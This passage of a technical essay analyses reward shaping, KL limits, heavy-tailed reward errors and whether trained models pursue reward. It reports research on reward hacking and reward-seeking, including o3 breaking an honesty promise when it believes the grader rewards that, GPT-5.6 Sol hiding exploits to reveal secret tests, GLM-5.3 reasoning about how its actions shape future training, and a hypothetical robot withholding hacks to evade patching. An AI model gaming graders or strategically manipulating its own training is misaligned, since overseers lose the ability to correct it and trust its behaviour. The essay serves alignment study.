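where w is e^(B/β) for answers with a utility of at least m and 1 for the rest. F falls steadily as m rises and is zero exactly at the best threshold, so the designer can find it by bisection, halving an interval again and again. For the three answers, she might start with the interval from 0 to 3. F(1.5) is 0.80, so the threshold is higher. F(2.25) is −1.07 and F(1.875) is −0.30, so it lies between 1.5 and 1.875. Nobody can average over every possible answer to a real prompt, so Wang and colleagues estimate F from a small sample, usually of 10.

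A hard threshold is fragile because a tiny change in an answer's score can move its reward from 0 to B. The paper also defines a soft version, B × σ(α(r_U − m)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When α is near 0, every answer earns about B/2, so the base model stays as it was. As α grows, the reward approaches the hard threshold. If the user's utility stays within the bound, some α serves the user at least as well as using that utility directly as the reward.

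The bound B is meant to limit reward hacking. Under the response formula, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(B/β), so the KL divergence from the base model is at most B/β. But a larger B never hurts the user in the game, because r_U is the true reward by assumption, so the designer has to choose B on grounds outside the theory.

### Four test settings

Wang and colleagues tested the method without retraining any language model, using two techniques that steer a model while it writes. ARGS uses the reward model to score each of the 10 most likely next tokens (words or word fragments), then adds the score, divided by β, to the token's log-probability. Controlled decoding uses a small extra network to predict the reward that the finished answer would get. In these tests, both techniques took the highest-scoring token, while the formula describes random sampling, so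 the follower only approximates the formula.

The four settings combined two base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with two sets of prompts, HH-RLHF and SHP. A different published reward model served as r_U for each base model. The table gives the average score under r_U and includes, for comparison, two simple ways of rescaling the reward.

| Setting and technique | Base model | Reward unshaped | Rescaled by minimum and maximum | Rescaled by mean and spread | Soft threshold |
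|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

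The soft threshold ranked first in every row, 0.06 to 0.27 ahead of the next best. Controlled decoding is missing for Llama because it didn't improve on the base model even with an unshaped reward.

GPT-4 also compared the answers on 300 prompts per setting. It rated the soft-threshold answer better or equal in 67% of comparisons with the unshaped reward, and in 70% and 67% with the two rescaled ones. These win-tie rates overstate the method's advantage because they count every tie in its favour. If a third of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67% against the other.

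### A learned model in place of the utility

The designer's utility in these tests is a learned reward model, and the method treats that model's scores as correct. In the three-answer example, one of the two high-scoring answers could actually be a hack worth −5 to the user.

| Which answer is the hack | Base model | Utility scaled to fit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the top score, 3 | −0.10 | −0.99 | −0.25 |
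| The one with a score of 2 | −0.70 | −0.72 | −1.77 |

The threshold reward limits the damage from a single extreme score, because a score of 300 earns no more than a score of 3. But an error that lifts a bad answer just over the threshold earns that answer the full B, which gives the language model a stronger incentive to produce it than the scaled utility would.

In the first of two checks, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward that guided the writing, then scored the answers with the original reward. Answers guided by the soft threshold scored 3.31 and 3.40 in two settings, almost the same as without noise, while those guided by the unshaped reward scored 3.14 and 3.31. This check provides little evidence about hacking, because a reward model's real errors favour the same kinds of answer every time and random noise does not.

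The second check is more relevant because one reward model guided the writing and a different one scored the result. Errors specific to the first model would therefore not raise the score.

| Guides the writing | Scores the answers | Unshaped | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 |

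The gain remained after each swap, though it was close to zero in the last. Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM ranked 40% of answer pairs in opposite orders and agreed on the best of ten answers for only 20% of prompts. The swaps can't reveal errors that both models share, which are plausible because both were trained to imitate similar human judgments. The method also worked with a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, but that test used only one reward model.

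None of these checks involves training, where thousands of updates can lead a model to exploit errors in the reward. Even the mild search in ARGS caused reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward strength 1/β from 0.5 to 2 without a bound, the average reward kept rising, but the win-tie rate against the plain base model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this. The bound provides most of the protection, and the threshold makes the best use of the reward range the bound allows.

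The bound is also looser in practice than B/β, because both techniques add a reward at every token. For an answer of T tokens, the proven limit on the divergence becomes TB/β, which is 1,280 when B is 10, β is 1 and T is 128.

A designer who distrusts her reward model could reduce rewards where its estimates are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such a reward by letting an imagined adversary shift the model's probabilities towards low values, with a penalty for larger shifts. If the model assigns equal probability to an answer being worth 0 or 10, the average is 5, but with an adversary of moderate strength the cautious reward is only 0.69. An answer that is certainly worth 4 still gets 4. This method doesn't correct estimates that are wrong but have little uncertainty.

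### Rewards with heavy tails

The KL term is meant to limit the harm from reward errors by keeping the model close to its reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose an answer's reward exceeds its true worth by more than t with probability e^(−√t). A policy could copy the base model except once in 100,000 answers, when it picks one whose error is above a million. This raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Choosing more extreme answers even more rarely can give the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that gain would need a divergence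 of at least 50. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that a policy exploiting rare, extreme errors would be hard to tell from the base model by its behavior.

The response formula also fails in this case because Z(x) is infinite. The language model can always improve on its response, so it has no best one. Real models have finitely many possible answers, so this never literally happens, but a large enough range of rewards has much the same effect.

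The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the answer's true quality. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL term then lets the policy's quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

They also examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found one that scored only about 1.9 above the usual level and that the base model would almost never produce. Producing it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a divergence of 13.35. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for those models, although ordinary hacking, like that seen with ARGS, can occur without heavy tails.

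A limit on the reward for each answer, like Wang and colleagues' B, rules out the catastrophic case because no answer's probability can grow by more than a fixed factor. An earlier version of the argument included a similar recommendation to cap the odds ratio of each action. Limiting the average reward instead can backfire. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy gains more by reducing its divergence, and it can keep the average high with the least divergence by hacking rarely and severely.

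Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. For the policy that hacks once in 100,000 answers, the KL divergence is 0.01 and the Rényi divergence is about 977. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, including the one in this example. Picking the best of n samples is similarly safe, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

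In their experiments, Rényi limits kept the learned reward closer to a trusted one than KL limits did. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by stretching the reward or by searching for token sequences that exploit it. The experiments show that Rényi limits work under these conditions, but not that ordinary training needs them.

Even with light tails, the strength of the KL term doesn't fully determine the true reward. Developers sometimes reset the base model to the current model partway through training. By the formula, k stages of training separated by such resets, each with strength β, should give the same policy as one stage with strength β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the learned reward behaved roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

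### The policy produces the reward model's data

So far the reward model has been fixed. It learns from comparisons of answers generated by some policy, usually the base model, and training then moves the policy away from those answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the old answers may not correct for this shift. A reward model that can't match human judgment everywhere fits best where it has data, and the best fit for the old answers is generally not the best fit for the new ones.

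They reuse the old comparisons but weight each one by how much more or less likely the policy has become to produce both answers. If the policy is now three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times as much. They retrain the reward model this way at intervals during training, without new labels, and report better results than standard methods on summarisation and chat tasks.

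The designer can also choose a reward model while accounting for its effect on the policy's answers. In 2023, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed PARL, a bilevel program whose upper level chooses the reward model that best predicts human judgments of the trained policy's answers, and whose lower level trains the policy on that reward. A change in the reward therefore also changes the data used to test it. PARL needs second derivatives of the policy's objective, which are impractical to compute for a large language model.

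Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the lower level by running the response formula backwards. If π is the best response to r, then

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / base(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the Z term cancels. The policy then serves as its own reward model, which leaves a single optimization problem. Its gradient has two parts. One is the update of direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other accounts for how the policy affects which answers people compare. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader, so their missing term covers the opposite effect, in which the policy's answers change the reward model.

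The leader's objective in these programs is accurate prediction, unlike in Wang and colleagues' work. Which of two equally good answers will be preferred can't be predicted better than by a coin toss, while a good answer is easy to tell from a terrible one. The upper level alone would therefore favour a policy that sometimes writes terrible answers, and only the lower level pushes the policy towards good ones. A designer who wants good answers has to check their quality separately.

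Newer methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the formula. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends SAIL's substitution from pairs to ranked lists of answers. In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) object that the substitution assumes a model can set each answer's probability separately. A neural network can't, because changing one answer's probability changes others. Gaur and colleagues instead use a solver penalty and prove that about ε⁻³·⁵ samples are enough. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the formula to estimate the designer's slope without second derivatives, but allows for a network that can't match the formula exactly.

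### Games between two policies

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) drops the reward model and lets two policies play each other. A leader policy writes an answer, then a follower policy reads it and writes another. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The follower tries to beat the leader's answer, and the leader tries to write one that is hard to beat.

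The game is meant for preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any reward has to rank one answer highest, and which one depends on which pairs people happened to compare. In the two-policy game, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader would win 45% of the time with A, 30% with B and 25% with C, so it chooses A.

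The follower is also useful after training. If the three groups are equally large, a user who wants A and draws at random from the three answers gets it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. If the follower supplies each new answer, the chances rise to 67% and 100%.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters as both leader and follower. Their preference model rated the follower's answers above the starting model's in 80% of comparisons, and above the leader's in 60.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark, corrected for length, was 44.6%, against 35.0% for the leader and 8.8% for the starting model. The follower was worse than the starting model at following precise instructions, scoring 61.9% against 67.5%.

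This game addresses how to write good answers when people disagree. It doesn't address which reward or penalty a designer should set, since neither policy chooses one and both train against the same fixed preference model. Pásztor and colleagues name their reliance on a representative preference model as a key limitation. If that model overrates some kind of bad answer, the follower learns to write such answers and the leader learns to write answers that compete with them.

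## Does a trained system respond as the model assumes?

The response formula for language models gives the policy that training would reach at its optimum. The "follower" here can mean either the training process, which adjusts a model's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely, or the trained model itself, which may or may not pursue reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot has learned hack B, which earns 10, and the designer tells it that B now carries a penalty of 5. If only the training process responds to reward, the robot keeps using B until further training changes it. If the trained robot pursues reward, it switches immediately to hack C, because C earns 9 and B now earns 5. Claims about where a long training run ends up require only that training finds high-scoring policies, but claims about how a finished model reacts to a new penalty, or behaves when nobody is scoring it,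 depend on what the model pursues.

### Is reward the target?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts litter in a bin. Training then strengthens the agent's computations about litter and bins. The agent may later discover the button and understand that pressing it would produce reward. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular drive to seize it and leaves it alone, even though a policy of pressing it would have a higher return.

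One reply is that a model can exploit a reward without reasoning about it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A well-known boat that learned to spin in circles was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking its tests, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. Turner's argument is about reward-seeking, and it leaves room for hacks that training happens to find. If his agent bumped into the button during training, the reward would strengthen button-pressing like any other behavior.

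Another reply uses Turner's own mechanism. A language model's pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, so the model can reason about what the grader will reward before it receives any reward. If acting on that reasoning scores well, training reinforces it. Ajeya Cotra made an early case in 2022 that training on human feedback would push capable models toward this kind of reasoning.

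The habit of asking what the grader wants also has an advantage over narrower tricks, because it works in many environments. Suppose each environment has its own trick, and the habit starts out 1,000 times less likely than any of them. Each of 100 updates makes whatever worked 10% more likely. If all the updates come from one environment, the trick and the habit become more likely at the same rate, and the habit stays 1,000 times less likely. If they are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick gets 10 updates and the habit gets all 100, which leaves it about five times as likely as any one trick. The post *Physics of RL* explores this tendency in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic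 scales.

Goals other than reward would also do well under this pressure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favours about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model might seek reward in order to survive training unchanged. It would look like an ideal follower only while the reward affected what happened to it.

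### Traits that spread without a reward

If the training process is the follower, the question becomes what it selects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer it with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies that output's probability. For a trait that anyone can read off the output itself,

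change in the average trait = covariance of ω and *s*.

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. The reward depends only on correctness. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 52%, matching the Price equation's covariance of 0.02. If training continues this way until every answer is correct, 60% will sound confident. Confident and hesitant correct answers earn the same reward, so the leader-follower model treats them as tied and does not predict the mix. The Price equation does predict it, from the answers the model gave before training.

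Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints, varying the hint to see whether the answer changed with it. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The covariances, summed over the run, closely matched the measured change.

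The example also fits poorly with an exact follower. When hints are right half the time, a model that always follows them earns 0.5 per question, while one that does the sums correctly earns 1. Training still moved the model towards following hints, the easier policy. The model may have been too small to do the sums reliably, in which case following hints was close to the best it could do, as novelty-seeking was for Sorg's birds. Either way, a designer who calculated the best response to her reward would have predicted correct arithmetic.

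Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If so, training on more kinds of task, a common remedy for loopholes, would weaken tricks that exploit a single environment but strengthen the tendency to work out what the grader will reward.

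### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues its developer's goals act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They wrote thousands of artificial memos, articles and papers describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The more the model's behaviour changes between copies to match the grader's preference, the more it seeks reward.

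The team needed both authorities because of an earlier failure. A model that learned only that the grader likes some coding style might adopt it because it inferred that users like it too. The documents described only what each authority wants, never how an AI behaves, so the model had nothing to imitate. The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

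They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in roughly 300 attempts per case.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
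|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise differed between the two beliefs by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. On 14 coding evaluations that used harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also generally rose during training, while comparisons that left the grader out changed relatively little. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 in a version that had learned to hack rewards.

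The late o3 thus behaved much more like the follower in the leader-follower model than the early one did, because its beliefs about the reward changed its behavior. The evidence is limited, though. The documents gave the models false beliefs, and the early version broke its promise much less often after either set than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues claim the result only for the kinds of task they tested, and developers normally add the safety training that these versions lacked. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

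A reward-seeker responds to the reward it believes is in force, which may differ from the one the designer wrote, so a penalty large enough on paper may not deter it. If a camera catches hack B one time in four, the penalty must exceed 16. If the robot thinks the camera catches it only one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 40. More training would correct that belief, but perhaps only for the situations the training covers. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behaviour may teach such a model where the grader checks without changing its preferences. The model would then avoid the behaviour where it expects to be checked, but perhaps not elsewhere.

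### Near-optimal and local responses

Training runs stop when the budget runs out, usually before reaching the optimum. The tolerance that restored a best penalty where none existed can allow for this too. In 2023, Gan and colleagues defined a robust Stackelberg equilibrium as the leader's best choice when the follower picks the response that is worst for her among those less than δ short of its own best. They proved that one exists for every δ above zero in games with finitely many actions. The usual optimistic equilibrium of such games is easy to compute, but they showed that even approximating the robust one closely is hard in general.

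The tolerance can change which penalties are best, as well as how large they should be. Suppose the designer can subtract at most 5 from any behaviour, and the robot always picks one behaviour. Penalties of 5 on all three hacks leave B at 5, C at 4 and D at 3, against 6 for cleaning. For any δ up to 1, only cleaning is near-best and she is sure of 10. With δ = 3.5, every hack is near-best and her worst case is −8, from hack D. Her worst case improves if she penalises only C and D. B then earns 10, cleaning earns 6 and the other two earn less, so the robot is certain to choose B and she gets −5.

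No single tolerance δ suits every system. The arithmetic model that followed hints fell short by about half of the highest possible reward, and few reward functions would guarantee much with a tolerance that large. The bound for noisy agents also depends on how much more reward the best response earns than the alternatives. Using a tolerance also means treating every near-best policy as a possible result of training, whereas training usually produces a policy close to the initial one.

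The amount of training a robot needs to change its behaviour can depend strongly on where it starts. Suppose the robot chooses between cleaning and one hack, its probabilities follow the usual exponential formula, and training moves its preferences along the exact gradient of expected reward. The designer has patched the hack, so cleaning now earns more. Compared with a robot that starts out cleaning 10% of the time, one that starts at 1% needs about 8 times as much training to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% needs about 750 times as much. After a long spell of hacking, a patch that is large enough can therefore look for a while as though it has failed. Real training works from samples and may never sample the better behaviour. Each of Soubki and colleagues' runs produced 12,800 answers, so a kind of answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would turn up in only about one run in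 eight.

Past rewards can also delay a learner's response to a penalty. Suppose the robot sees what each behaviour would have earned in every round and picks the one with the highest average so far. After 100 rounds without penalties, the hack averages 10 and cleaning 6. A penalty of 5 then cuts the hack's reward to 5 per round, but the hack's average falls below 6 only after another 400 rounds. With a penalty of 20, this takes 25 rounds. An exact follower would switch to cleaning immediately under either penalty.

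In 2025, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang studied a leader who faces a learner of roughly this kind, which rarely picks an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. Earlier work had shown that the number of rounds needed to find the leader's best commitment can grow exponentially with the number of the agent's actions. They looked instead for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a commitment that no nearby commitment improves on by more than a small amount ε. Their algorithm finds one in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, provided the payoffs include a little randomness. The number of rounds still grows exponentially as ε shrinks, which they proved is unavoidable. A local optimum may also give the leader little, as the stationary points did in the cleaning robot's problem.

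### When the designer will revise the reward

A designer who patches the reward after seeing each result is playing a repeated game, because she commits to each version only until the next result. An agent that foresees her revisions may do better overall by giving up reward early on.

Suppose the robot's only options are cleaning and hack B. In round 1 there are no penalties. If the robot uses B in round 1, the designer penalises it by 5 in round 2, and otherwise she leaves the reward unchanged. Round 2 lasts five times as long as round 1, as it might if round 1 were a test and round 2 the main run.

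| Robot's plan | Robot's reward | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best response in each round: hack, then clean | 10 + 30 = 40 | −5 + 50 = 45 |
| Hold back: clean, then hack | 6 + 50 = 56 | 10 − 25 = −15 |

The robot that looks ahead cleans in round 1, although hacking is its best response to the current reward. The designer sees good behaviour, concludes that her reward needs no patch, and ends up with 60 fewer points than she would with the short-sighted robot. Even if she audits between the rounds and might find the unused hack, holding back in round 1 earns the robot more unless the chance of finding it is above 80%.

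With hack C also available, the robot can do better than cleaning by using C in round 1, letting the designer patch it, and then using B, for a total of 59. The designer finds and fixes a hack, as in ordinary patching, but ends with −30, the same as if she had never patched.

Ordinary training works against such plans. Whenever the robot tries B in round 1, it earns 10 instead of 6, and training makes B more likely. To keep B in reserve, the robot has to avoid trying it and care about rewards beyond the current round, which that round's score gives it no reason to do. The plan therefore works only if the robot has acquired longer-term goals and reasons about its own training.

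There are early signs of that reasoning. Højmark and Newman noticed it while reviewing transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a language model (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the behaviour. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

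GLM-5.3 appeared to think that its developers intended the goals it was protecting, so its reason for holding back from misbehaviour was the opposite of the robot's. But the robot's plan requires the same kind of reasoning, and a model with different goals could use it to keep them. The transcripts show occasional thoughts in a finished model, not a plan carried out over successive rounds of training, which would take far more consistency.

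### Worst case or misleading picture

The argument for treating the leader-follower model as a useful worst case is that strong optimisation tends to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If an unacceptable behaviour earns more than every acceptable one, more training or capability makes the system more likely to adopt it, whether or not the system ever thinks about reward. Recent models are good at finding such behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, which tests AI systems before release. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A designer who works out the system's best response learns about weak points that an ordinary run might not expose for months.

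Critics can reply that the best response isn't a worst case, because models that follow wrong hints do worse than it, both for themselves and for the designer. In another well-known case, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right. Running right and going for the coin earn the same reward in training and differ only when somebody moves the coin. A pessimistic designer would catch this tie if her utility covered levels with the coin elsewhere, but not if she looked only at the training levels. The leader-follower model can also mislead readers into thinking that the finished system wants the reward. That seems largely wrong for the spinning boat and partly right for the late version of o3, and the difference affects what to expect each to do with no grader present.

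The model is more reliable when it predicts a hack than when it predicts none. If it shows that a hack would earn more reward than honest work, the designer has good reason to fix it, even if no training run has found it yet. If it shows no such hack, she knows that training would be safe at its optimum under the reward as written, but not whether her run will reach that optimum or what the trained system will do once it believes that nobody is checking.
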